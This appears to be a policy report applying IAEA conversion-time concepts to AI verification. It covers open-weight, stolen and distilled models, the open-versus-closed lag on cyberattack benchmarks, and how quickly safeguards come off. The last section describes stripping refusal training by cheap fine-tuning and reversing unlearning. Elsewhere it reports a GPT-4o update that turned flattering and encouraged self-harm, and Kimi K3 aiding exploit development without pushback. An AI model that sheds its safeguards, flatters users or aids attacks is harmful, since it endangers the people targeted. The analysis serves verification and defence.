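# How quickly existing AI model weights can be turned to dangerous use, and what that means for detecting diverted compute

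## What conversion time means for nuclear material and for AI

In nuclear inspection, conversion time is the time a state would need to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, uses it to decide how often inspectors should visit a plutonium store or a reactor, because a visit after the bomb is ready comes too late. People designing verification for artificial intelligence (AI) agreements have borrowed much of the IAEA's practice, applying it to computer chips instead of uranium. Under such an agreement, states would declare their large holdings of AI chips, and inspectors would look for compute diversion, meaning the use of declared or monitored chips for a purpose the agreement forbids.

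How long inspectors have to detect a violation depends on how much work the violator still has to do. Training a powerful AI model from scratch takes a large number of chips and usually months. Someone who already has a copy of such a model may need only hours or days on modest equipment to change what it does. A detection deadline based on training time could therefore be too long to catch this kind of modification.

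### Why nuclear inspectors work to deadlines

IAEA safeguards are the accounting and inspections by which the agency verifies that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use. States without nuclear weapons accept them under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. The agency cannot physically stop a government from emptying a plutonium store, but it can raise the odds that other governments find out while they can still act. The 2022 edition of the agency's *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) describes deterrence as working "through the risk of early detection", but says that nobody can really quantify the effect. The 2001 edition (IAEA, 2002) also describes the opponent the agency plans against as a state that has chosen its whole sequence of steps to keep the risk of discovery low until at least one device exists, so inspectors have to detect the effort before that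 sequence ends.

Two quantities set the timetable for this aim. One is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material with which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium. For high-enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. These figures allow for processing losses, and the IAEA warns against confusing them with critical masses.

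The other quantity is conversion time, and the assumptions behind it matter as much as the numbers. The IAEA assumes that every facility the state needs already exists, that the state has tested its processes (for instance by making dummy components from a substitute material), and that the non-nuclear parts of the device are finished and tested. It leaves out the time needed to transport the diverted material to the workshop, to assemble the device and to do anything after that. Conversion time therefore covers only one stretch of work, done by people who have rehearsed it. The agency applies these pessimistic assumptions to every state. Its Safeguards Criteria, the standard list of inspection activities it drew up between 1988 and 1995, rest on the premise that no state's ability to convert material can be ruled out, whatever inspectors know about that state.

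| Starting material | Conversion time | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal (2001 edition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or high-enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 8 kg plutonium; 25 kg uranium-235 | One month |
| Pure compounds such as oxides; unirradiated mixtures; scrap | 1–3 weeks | As above | One month |
| Plutonium or high-enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | As above | Three months |
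| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium; thorium | 3–12 months | 75 kg uranium-235 (or 10 t natural or 20 t depleted uranium); 20 t thorium | One year |

Conversion times rise with the amount of processing left. Metal needs little more than shaping. To use the plutonium in irradiated fuel, the spent rods from a reactor, a state has to separate it chemically from radioactive fission products. Low-enriched uranium, the ordinary fuel of nuclear power stations, needs further enrichment, an industrial process that raises the share of uranium-235. The IAEA mainly distinguishes between direct-use material, which can go into a weapon without further enrichment or transmutation in a reactor, and indirect-use material, which needs one of those steps first.

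Starting from an existing stock of material also saves the work that somebody has already put into it. The Australian foreign ministry (DFAT) paper *The categorisation of nuclear material in the context of integrated safeguards* gives the separation work needed to enrich uranium, starting from 5,640 kilograms of natural uranium: 3,180 units to reach the 3.6 per cent typical of reactor fuel, and 5,000 units to reach the 93 per cent of weapons-grade uranium. Someone who starts from reactor fuel therefore has nearly two-thirds of the enrichment work already done. AI models are a similar but more extreme case.

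The table's last column lists what the 2001 edition calls timeliness detection goals, which the agency used to decide how often to inspect. It reasoned that the time allowed for detection should roughly match the conversion time, but the one-month goal for metal is three to four times the conversion time, which is one reason critics call the goals too slow. The IAEA could allow itself longer where it had concluded that a country had no undeclared nuclear material or activities. DFAT records that under the resulting scheme, "integrated safeguards", the goal for irradiated fuel went from three months to a year. The goal for unirradiated direct-use material stayed at one month.

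The timeliness detection goals of one month, three months and one year date from the 2001 edition, though people who quote them often treat them as current definitions. The 2022 edition's chapter on safeguards concepts has no entry for a timeliness detection goal and none of the three figures, but the conversion times are the same in both editions. The 2022 edition also changes the definition of detection time from the maximum time that may pass between a diversion and its discovery to an estimate of the time available for detecting a step on the way to a weapon. The IAEA still uses conversion time to determine how timely detection must be under the Safeguards Criteria, and its inspection goal for a facility still has a timeliness component. For the plans it now tailors to each state, it refers to performance targets, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant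 quantity within some period.

People discussing detection deadlines can easily overlook the probability of detection. For checks that rely on accounting, the 2001 edition set a "high" detection probability at 90 per cent and a "low" one at 20 per cent. An inspectorate that meets a one-month schedule at the low probability will miss most diversions.

Applying these terms to AI requires separating actual times from an inspectorate's targets. Detection time is the actual time from a violation to its discovery. The timeliness goal is the longest detection time the inspectorate aims to allow. Response time is the time from discovery to action that stops the harm.

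### What a model is made of

The AI models at issue consist of weights, a very large set of numbers. To answer a question, a computer combines the user's text with those numbers in a long series of multiplications and additions, which produces more text, computer code or an image. The weights are stored in ordinary files, and anyone with a copy can run and modify the model. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how well the United States government could respond to AI-related threats, cites Nevo and colleagues to explain that a thief would want the weights because they embody the computing, data and algorithmic improvements that went into the model, so that in some cases a person who acquires them can use the full model at a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. No theft is necessary if the model is open-weight, meaning that its developer has published the weights for download.

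Training sets a model's weights. The first and usually the largest stage is pre-training, in which the computer repeatedly adjusts the weights on very large datasets, typically so that the model gets better at predicting the next fragment of a text. Everything after that is post-training. One form of it is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour the trainer wants. Another is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the computer shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report 2026, an international review of the scientific evidence, finds that improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training. Someone who has only another party's pre-trained weights can therefore still improve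 on them through post-training.

Engineers measure training compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as multiplying two numbers. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* relays the same review's estimate that the largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. The usual unit for hardware is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, or about 990 trillion FLOP a second at 16-bit precision. At that theoretical top speed, which real training does not reach, 100,000 such chips would need about twelve days for 10²⁶ FLOP, and a single chip would need some 3,200 years. A job one hundred-thousandth the size would take the single chip twelve days. These calculations don't show how much compute a given modification needs, but they show why the size of the remaining job determines whether an inspector should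 look for a large data center or a machine that fits on a desk.

Most developers try to stop their models from giving dangerous help, using measures in or around the model called model safeguards. These are unrelated to IAEA safeguards. A developer may train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and watch for suspicious customers. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), developers now layer such measures across training, deployment and monitoring after release, so that one can fail without the whole defence failing. Much of that layering depends on the developer running the model. When someone else runs a private copy, the developer's filters and monitoring are absent, and only the safeguards trained into the weights remain. Tamper resistance is how well a model safeguard survives changes made by someone who holds the weights.

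### The same rule applied to AI

The IAEA's definition of conversion time applies to AI almost term by term, although no AI inspectorate exists to publish an official version. For AI, conversion time is the time from starting work on diverted chips or acquired weights to having a model with the dangerous capability. As the IAEA does for a bomb-maker, the definition assumes that the violator is well prepared. The chips are ready and powered, the training data and staff are in place, and the software works because the team has rehearsed on harmless tasks, much as a weapons programme rehearses with dummy components. The definition excludes the time needed to obtain the chips or weights, which corresponds to transport time for nuclear material. It also excludes the time to harm, which is the interval between the model gaining the capability and actual damage.

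On this definition, chips that must still pre-train a model resemble low-enriched uranium. They are valuable and worth counting, but producing anything dangerous with them still takes a long industrial process and a large installation. Capable weights that already exist resemble finished metal, because pre-training, the counterpart of enrichment, is done. They need only some fine-tuning or RL, or for certain purposes no further work. The IAEA's distinction between direct-use and indirect-use material fits rather well here. Weights are direct-use material if a holder can reach the dangerous capability without further pre-training, and an idle chip is indirect-use material.

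A model that has dangerous knowledge but refuses to share it is also a partial counterpart to irradiated fuel, which contains plutonium that radiation makes hard to get at. DFAT raises the concern that this "self-protection" fades as the radioactivity decays, leaving old fuel easier to divert and reprocess than its category implies. A model's refusals don't weaken with age, but they last only until the holder trains them away. If that can be done quickly, the model should be classed with nuclear material in metal form rather than with irradiated fuel.

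The standard IAEA agreement tells inspectors to concentrate on material from which a state could readily make weapons, so they check unirradiated plutonium monthly and natural uranium less often. Applied to AI, that principle would focus most verification effort on model weights, whereas proposals for verifying AI agreements mostly focus on chips. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), frame their goals around limits on pre-training compute, which they call a proxy for the danger they would rather measure directly.

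There are good reasons for the choice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists what chips and nuclear material share: civil and military uses, heavy capital costs, countable quantities, and a concentrated supply chain with natural points of control. Baker argued in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) that, with preparation, most of the foreseeable difficulties in checking very compute-intensive AI development through its hardware are ones that nuclear arms control has already overcome. He limited the claim to such development and added that checks on chips cannot address every important risk from AI. Modifying a finished model may well fall outside his limit, since it need not be compute-intensive.

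### Where the analogy fails

Several of the things that make nuclear deadlines workable depend on plutonium being a physical substance. Model weights are information, and a copy is identical to the original. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) says open-weight models are closer to encryption software than to centrifuges, because both circulate as files that anyone can copy, and concludes that governance should move to the hardware. That conclusion is sound for models that nobody has trained yet. For weights already in circulation, it holds only if modifying them takes hardware that somebody monitors, and a small modification job can run on chips that no agreement covers.

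Copying also defeats the method nuclear inspectors use to notice a loss. A facility lists every item of nuclear material it holds, inspectors count and measure the material, and the IAEA compares the results with the declarations. If someone has removed 8 kilograms of plutonium, the next count comes out 8 kilograms short, unless the thief has falsified the records or left dummy items in its place. Copying weights leaves the originals where they were, so a count would find nothing missing. The copying may leave traces in a company's network logs, which an investigator might find. If the weights have been published, anyone can download them, so there is no theft to trace.

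Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines how far the IAEA's toolkit can make up for this. She looked for counterparts in model development and in compute to 24 of the tools the agency uses to evaluate states, and judged whether each counterpart was feasible technically, institutionally, politically and in the time available. Of the three she discusses in detail, a shared database of public information about AI, modelled on one that the IAEA refreshes twice a day, scores high for feasibility because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting by developers scores in the middle. The counterpart of the nuclear inventory, a confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre, scores low because it would require a central body with the power to demand it.

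The tool that scored low is the one a detection deadline needs most. Public databases and voluntary reports may raise suspicions, but a deadline depends on regular counts against a declared stock. The list Krawec has in mind covers chips, memory, storage units, networking and cooling equipment, so an inspector could confirm that every storage unit was in its rack without learning anything about the files on it.

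The IAEA distinguishes between a correct declaration, in which everything listed is really there, and a complete one, which leaves nothing out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) starts from the same distinction. Nuclear inspectors learned to worry about completeness in the 1990s, after undeclared material and activities were discovered in countries that had accepted full inspection. For weights, completeness may be out of reach, because a state can truthfully declare all its copies and have another one the next day.

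Model weights, unlike plutonium, are not used up. Each additional bomb needs another significant quantity of plutonium, which means a new diversion and a new chance of detection, whereas one set of weights can serve any number of people for any number of purposes. Conversion may also need doing only once, because the modified model is itself a file. If the first person to strip a model of its safeguards publishes the result, everyone else's conversion time is the time it takes to download it. Recovery is also less effective for weights, since inspectors who recover stolen plutonium have undone the diversion, but police who seize a server have removed only one copy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, reports the judgement of Sastry and colleagues that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine hardware-based controls.

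There is also no agreed significant quantity for AI. Counting copies is pointless, because one is enough. An inspectorate would want to measure capability, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that AI capabilities offer nothing equivalent to the centrifuges, isotopic ratios and traces of fissile material that IAEA inspectors can check. The remaining option is to measure computing power, and draft agreements do set thresholds in FLOP or in chips. Eight kilograms of plutonium is as dangerous now as it was in 2001, but a compute threshold has to fall over time, because better algorithms lower the compute that a dangerous capability requires. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, makes this point and adds that any given threshold also becomes harder to police, because better hardware fits the same compute into smaller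 buildings and new training methods spread it over scattered machines.

Conversion times drift for the same reasons, even for violators who have no weights to start from. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause AI development while their stocks of chips keep growing, with compute doubling every six months. A country that begins six months behind would need twelve months to catch up with the halted leader if it cheated at the start of the pause. If it waited two years before cheating, it would need 5.74 months, although the gap in capability would be the same. The inputs come from a scenario and Gan does not offer them as estimates, so the exact figures are not reliable. The mechanism is more plausible, because chips bought for permitted uses also shorten a forbidden training run. An AI inspectorate would have to revise its conversion times every year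 or so, whereas the IAEA has published the same table twice in two decades.

None of this makes deadlines useless. What it does is shift the place where the time has to come from. A deadline for detecting compute diversion can prevent harm only when

detection time + response time < conversion time + time to harm.

A state that has chips but no capable model must still pre-train one, and that conversion time alone may give inspectors enough time to work. For someone who already holds capable weights, conversion time may shrink almost to nothing. Inspectors then have only the time to harm, which may differ greatly between an attack on a computer network and the making of a biological weapon, for example. A detection deadline also applies only if the diversion involves chips that an inspectorate can see. A verification designer therefore cannot apply one timeliness goal to all AI threats, and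 has to decide for which of them a deadline for detecting compute diversion is still useful.

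## Find out which capable weights exist and who can get them

Conversion time depends on what a violator starts with, so a verification designer has to know who holds capable weights before setting a deadline. There are four ways to get them. Anyone can download a model whose developer has published it. A thief can copy a closed model, whose developer keeps the weights and sells access over the internet. A state may have a laboratory on its territory that trained a capable model. And a developer can approximate another developer's model by distillation, which means training its own model on that model's outputs.

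### Published weights

As of November 2026, the most capable open-weight model is probably Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that Moonshot put the weights on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, in the first week of the month. Moonshot's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. The model ranks first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall on Agent Arena, which scores models on real working sessions, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

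K3.1 Pro has some close rivals. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open models, dates GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, to 4 September. According to the Russian-language article *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), the French company Mistral published the trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4 a few days before K3.1 Pro came out, and claimed that its model led other open-weight models on two programming tests.

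IT之家 also published company-reported scores comparing K3.1 Pro with the leading closed models. Of the three tests, Terminal-Bench measures general command-line work, and the other two are about cyberattacks. ExploitBench, for example, measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks.

| Model | Weights | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (%) | ExploitBench (%) | ExploitGym (%) |
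|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | Published | 65.7 | 74.7 | 20.7 |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Published | 41.8 | 54.4 | 15.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | Closed | 57.9 | 83.0 | 30.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Closed | 66.4 | 91.0 | 34.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Closed | 58.2 | 100 | 42.4 |

K3.1 Pro matches the best closed models on general computer work but trails them by 8 to 25 points on ExploitBench. Part of that gap is deliberate. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training to limit misuse, and the published version solves 81 per cent of the problems on one of the company's internal tests, compared with 90.5 per cent for an unrestricted version.

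Anyone may download the model, but running it takes a lot of hardware. IT之家 puts the files at about 5.6 terabytes at 16-bit precision, or 1.4 terabytes compressed. The larger version takes about twelve hours to download at one gigabit a second. Holding the smaller one in memory takes about eighteen H100 chips, or three ordinary eight-chip servers. A company, a university or a well-funded criminal group can rent that much. Someone with a gaming computer has to wait for a smaller model of similar ability, though perhaps not for long. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year.

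Moonshot's licence lets users modify and redistribute the model. Its conditions concern large businesses, such as a firm that sells access to the model and earns more than 20 million dollars a year. Those terms give Moonshot a claim against a cloud company that breaks them, but they will hardly deter someone already planning a crime.

Downloads leave little evidence that an inspector could use. Interconnects counted about 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 within its first month, but one user may download a model many times, and one download can supply many users. Publishing weights is also irreversible. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o, a closed model, after outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made it excessively flattering and led it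 to encourage self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, because nobody can reliably stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a closed model gets one as capable as the best laboratories have, without waiting for anyone to publish an equivalent. At first, only the thief and whoever the thief works for can use the copy. A state intelligence service would probably keep it to itself, while a criminal might sell it or post it online. Once posted, it is as available as any open-weight model.

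The theft may leave a trace. If the leading closed models are about as large as K3.1 Pro, a thief has to move terabytes out of a guarded data centre, and a transfer of that size can show up in network records. An insider who carried the weights out on storage devices would leave different evidence, and perhaps less. If the theft is discovered, other governments learn that somebody's conversion time has just become much shorter, though discovery doesn't recover the copy.

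No theft of a leading closed model's weights has been publicly confirmed. The known leaks involved less capable models that their developers had already shared with outsiders. In March 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model on a public forum, about a week after Meta began giving them to approved researchers. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive acknowledged that an early-access customer's employee had leaked an older model.

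Thieves have taken secrets other than weights from AI companies. In 2023 an intruder read an internal forum at OpenAI but, as far as is publicly known, did not reach the systems that hold the models. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. These cases show that both outsiders and employees can get past the defences of companies that hold weights.

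The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. A company may never notice that someone has copied its weights, and if it does notice, it has commercial reasons to keep quiet.

### A state's own laboratory

Most of the models in this comparison come from laboratories in the United States and China, and Mistral is in France. A government does not automatically have the weights of every model trained by a company on its territory, but it has powers over that company that foreign governments lack. If it can decide who gets a model, it may also be able to demand a copy. In June 2026, the United States temporarily restricted the distribution of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to the Russian-language article on Mistral.

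Weights trained by a state's domestic laboratory are the hardest for an inspectorate to deal with, because there is no acquisition to detect. The laboratory trained the model lawfully, perhaps before any agreement existed, and the weights are still on the servers where it made them. If the state turns to a forbidden use, the first outward sign may be a short post-training job in a data centre that runs such jobs every day. Only the state can remove the risk, by deleting the weights, and other governments would struggle to confirm that it had deleted every copy.

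Such a state may also hold models that outsiders have never seen. Epoch AI notes that the leading closed labs sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The new weights reproduce some of the stronger model's abilities. Distillation is slower than theft because the developer needs a reasonably capable model to start with, and chips and time for the training. But it requires no break-in, because the stronger model's owner sells the answers.

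Distillation shows up in the customer records of the model's owner as unusual volumes of similar questions from accounts that seem to belong together. The owner can close those accounts to limit further copying, but it cannot take back the answers or the model trained on them. If the distiller then publishes its model, as several Chinese developers routinely do, everyone else can use it too.

Laboratories have been much more open about distillation than about theft. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled its models, and it repeated the accusation to a US congressional committee in February 2026. That same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of running about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that had exchanged more than 16 million messages with its Claude models. Google also reported attempts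 to copy the reasoning of its Gemini models, including one campaign of over 100,000 prompts. All these reports come from the companies themselves, which compete with the firms they accuse. The reports show that many answers were extracted, but not how much of any Chinese model's ability came from them.

Distillation probably copies some abilities better than others. A distiller sees only the answers the stronger model gives customers, and the public versions of leading American models have safeguards against dangerous requests. In July 2026 a headline in The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was so far behind on cyberattacks. That would fit the table, where K3.1 Pro matches closed models on ordinary computer work but falls behind on exploits. But Moonshot's removal of cybersecurity data would produce the same pattern, and the scores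 alone are not enough to distinguish the two causes.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Most people who might misuse a model don't have an AI lab and can't break into one. They have to wait until someone publishes a good enough model, so the lag between closed and open-weight models matters a lot.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January. It used its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world had not been significantly better. The lag is the time since that date.

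The length of the lag depends on how "significantly" is defined. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from randomly resampled test results, and it counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of those recalculations. When Epoch required the open-weight model's central score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. The choice matters for models such as Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot published in April 2026. It scored 151.6, between GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5), but its uncertainty range was 148.4 to 159.3. One can therefore defend several different release dates for the most recent model it had caught up with.

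Epoch gives two reasons why even six months may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. And the index can't include closed models that laboratories have not released. On the first reason, Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 465* that open-weight models can look strong on the surface but sometimes lack closed models' ability to generalise. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but Epoch's observation about private tests is consistent with the claim.

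The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, looked at cyberattacks only. In its July 2026 study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 from June 2026 did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it. In a second kind of test, models had to carry out a complete attack on a simulated network without help. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier.

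AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance. GLM-5.2 was a fair choice to test because CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that it probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model when it was released. But AISI's figures come from only two recent models, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about anything other than cyber.

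Other estimates for cyber are similar. Epoch's cyber index gave a lag of six to seven months in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model. The Decoder reported that a Lyptus Research study of 291 tasks found a lag of about 5.7 months. The study also found that the length of cyber tasks leading models can handle has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, which implies that the best open-weight model can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model can. Hugging Face, which hosts most open-weight models, estimates a shorter lag of two to five months for models in general, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*.

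It is hard to tell whether the lag is shrinking. AISI measured a longer lag of six to ten months for the open-weight models of early and mid-2025, so the lag has narrowed on its tests. But Epoch's general figure rose from an average of three months between 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. A designer would do better to assume a lag of four to seven months for cyber and remeasure often than to project either trend.

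### Testing a forecast

If the lag is a useful guide, it should predict when an open-weight model will match a particular achievement. One test is "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack from AISI that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. A closed model first completed it in April 2026. With AISI's lag of four to seven months, the first open-weight model should complete it between August and November 2026.

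It happened a few days earlier than forecast. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 a week after its launch and published the results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. Moonshot was then still only selling access to the model, but it had promised to publish the weights by 27 July and did so, according to the newsletter *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*.

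On average, however, K3 reached only step 17, against 28.5 for the leading American models. AISI had calculated its lag from average progress, and K3 had not caught up on that measure. The two best American models completed the attack in six and seven attempts out of ten. K3 did so in one out of ten, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, a separate assessment, similarly found that K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 at sustained attacks but had no confirmed success on the hardest set of problems.

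Which measure matters depends on what happens to an attacker who fails. AISI estimated that one full-length run of GLM-5.2 on this network cost about $46. If K3 costs something similar, ten attempts would cost less than $500, and an attacker who can keep trying needs only one to work. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a real network, nine failed attempts might well expose the attacker, and then the average would be the better guide.

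The same arithmetic also gives a forecast for reliable completion. The best closed models had managed six or seven successes in ten by 23 July at the latest. Adding four to seven months suggests that an open-weight model will match that record between late November 2026 and late February 2027, or earlier if the closed models reached it well before July. K3.1 Pro may already be close. UK AISI and CAISI measured K3 at 32 per cent on ExploitBench, when the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent. Three months later Moonshot reported 74.7 per cent for K3.1 Pro. The company may have run the test under more favourable conditions, so only an independent test on the network itself can show whether K3.1 Pro is that reliable.

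### The lag as a warning period

When a closed model first shows a dangerous ability, its developer's filters and monitoring still apply to everyone who uses it. Meanwhile, government institutes can measure what the model can do, and security teams with access can use it to find and fix weaknesses. AISI therefore describes the lag before an open-weight model has the same ability as preparation time.

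For threats that published weights make possible, the lag therefore partly serves the same purpose as conversion time in nuclear inspection, because defenders can use it to estimate roughly how long they have. But since someone who downloads a published model diverts nothing, the lag does not give inspectors a deadline, and defenders can use the warning only to prepare.

The lag can mislead as a warning because it is an average, and harm may depend on the first model to get through, as K3 showed. Defenders also get much less warning about a particular model than the lag suggests. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July, and the official test results came out four days before that deadline. Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights about twelve days later. Defenders who wait to see what a specific open-weight model can do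 will have days to act, so they need to start when a closed model first shows the ability.

The lag is counted from when outsiders can first measure a closed model, and a laboratory may have been using the model internally for some time before then. That delay gives outsiders less warning of the open-weight version, though it does not make that version arrive sooner.

The lag also differs between subjects. On BioMysteryBench, a biology test, Moonshot reported 80.6 per cent for K3.1 Pro, and the leading closed models scored between 78.9 and 81.9 per cent. These scores show no lag, though the test does not measure the ability to make weapons. A designer who applied the cyber lag to biological threats could overestimate the time available by months.

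Developers' decisions can lengthen the lag or end it. Moonshot lengthened it a little by withholding cybersecurity data. But a model from DeepSeek, which usually publishes its weights, scored 85.7 per cent on the internal test where K3.1 Pro scored 81 per cent. Restraint by one developer may therefore add little delay if its competitors don't do the same.

Finally, the lag delays only people who have to wait for publication. A state with its own frontier laboratory, or a thief with a copy of a closed model, has the capability as soon as the laboratory does. Their only delay is the time they need to modify the model and put it to use.

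## Estimate how long model safeguards last once someone holds the weights

Someone who has obtained capable weights may find that the model refuses to help with an attack. How long this delays them depends on whether the developer relied on refusal training, filters around the model, or leaving dangerous material out of the training data.

### Filters stay behind with the developer

A thief who copies a closed model doesn't get its filters, because they run on the developer's servers. A developer can publish a filter along with a model's weights, but Casper and colleagues call such tools trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. In a state's own laboratory, the people who run the filter can turn it off.

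In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with American closed models whose outside safeguards had been disabled, according to NIST, the American standards agency that includes CAISI. The American models' scores are therefore a better guide to what someone who stole the weights would get than to what a paying customer gets.

Filters add nothing to conversion time, and neither do a developer's powers to suspend accounts or withdraw a model from sale.

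### Refusals are in the weights, but so is the knowledge

Refusal training does travel with the weights. After pre-training, the developer trains the model on examples of dangerous requests and refusals, or uses RL to reward it for refusing. By then the model has learned chemistry, biology and programming from its pre-training data, and refusal training leaves most of that knowledge in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into how models work internally, relays Jain and colleagues' explanation that safety fine-tuning often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities that are still there. Someone who holds the weights can remove that wrapper with more fine-tuning.

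Some developers have gone further and tried "unlearning", which is training meant to erase or scramble a subject the model has learned. It has mostly had the same problem. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, cite a series of studies in which a few steps of fine-tuning restored the supposedly erased ability. They conclude that an ability is extremely hard to remove once a model has learned it in pre-training.

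The wrapper explanation also implies that an attacker gains only what the model already knows, since removing refusals teaches it nothing new. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much that is by testing Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, before and after removing their safeguards. The tests recorded how often each model complied with dangerous requests and what share of technical questions on related subjects it answered correctly. The technical questions were harmless enough that models rarely refused them, so the tests could measure knowledge separately from willingness to comply. Multiplying the two rates gave a rough score for dangerous capability.

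Suppose a model knows 70 per cent of the technical answers but complies with only 10 per cent of dangerous requests. Its score is the product of the two, 7 per cent. Raising compliance to 90 per cent lifts the score to 63 per cent. The same change would lift a smaller model that knows only 30 per cent of the answers from 3 to 27 per cent. Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in the real models, where the gap between the protected and stripped versions widened with model size. Larger models therefore have more dangerous capability for refusal training to suppress, and the training is no harder to remove.

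The score is only a proxy, because multiple-choice questions test whether a model has certain facts, and an attacker needs much more than facts. Dombrowski and colleagues would have preferred a test of realistic dangerous requests with expert answers, but they knew of none and thought publishing one could itself be a security risk.

Some models have little refusal training to remove. The trade site Forkast quotes the official assessment of Kimi K3 as finding that the model helped with exploit development and offensive operations "without pushback". The tests used simulated systems, and K3 may behave differently on other subjects. But anyone who downloaded K3 could start using it for cyberattacks at once.

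### How fast refusals come off

People still quote two early studies that set expectations for how easily safeguards can be removed. In one, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) worked on a model that Meta had given extensive safety training. With one chip and less than $200, they cut its refusal rate to about 1 per cent on two sets of harmful requests, and it did as well as before on two tests of general ability.

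A year later, the cost had fallen to a few dollars at most. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports that standard methods removed the safety training from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 in five minutes for less than 50 cents, and from the 70-billion version in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Newer methods cut those times to one minute and 30 minutes. All of this ran on a single chip. The paper estimates that such work took hundreds of chip-hours in 2022 and tens in 2023, so the computing needed fell at least a hundredfold in two years. It also reports that the change fits into a file of under 100 megabytes, which others can add to their own copies of the model.

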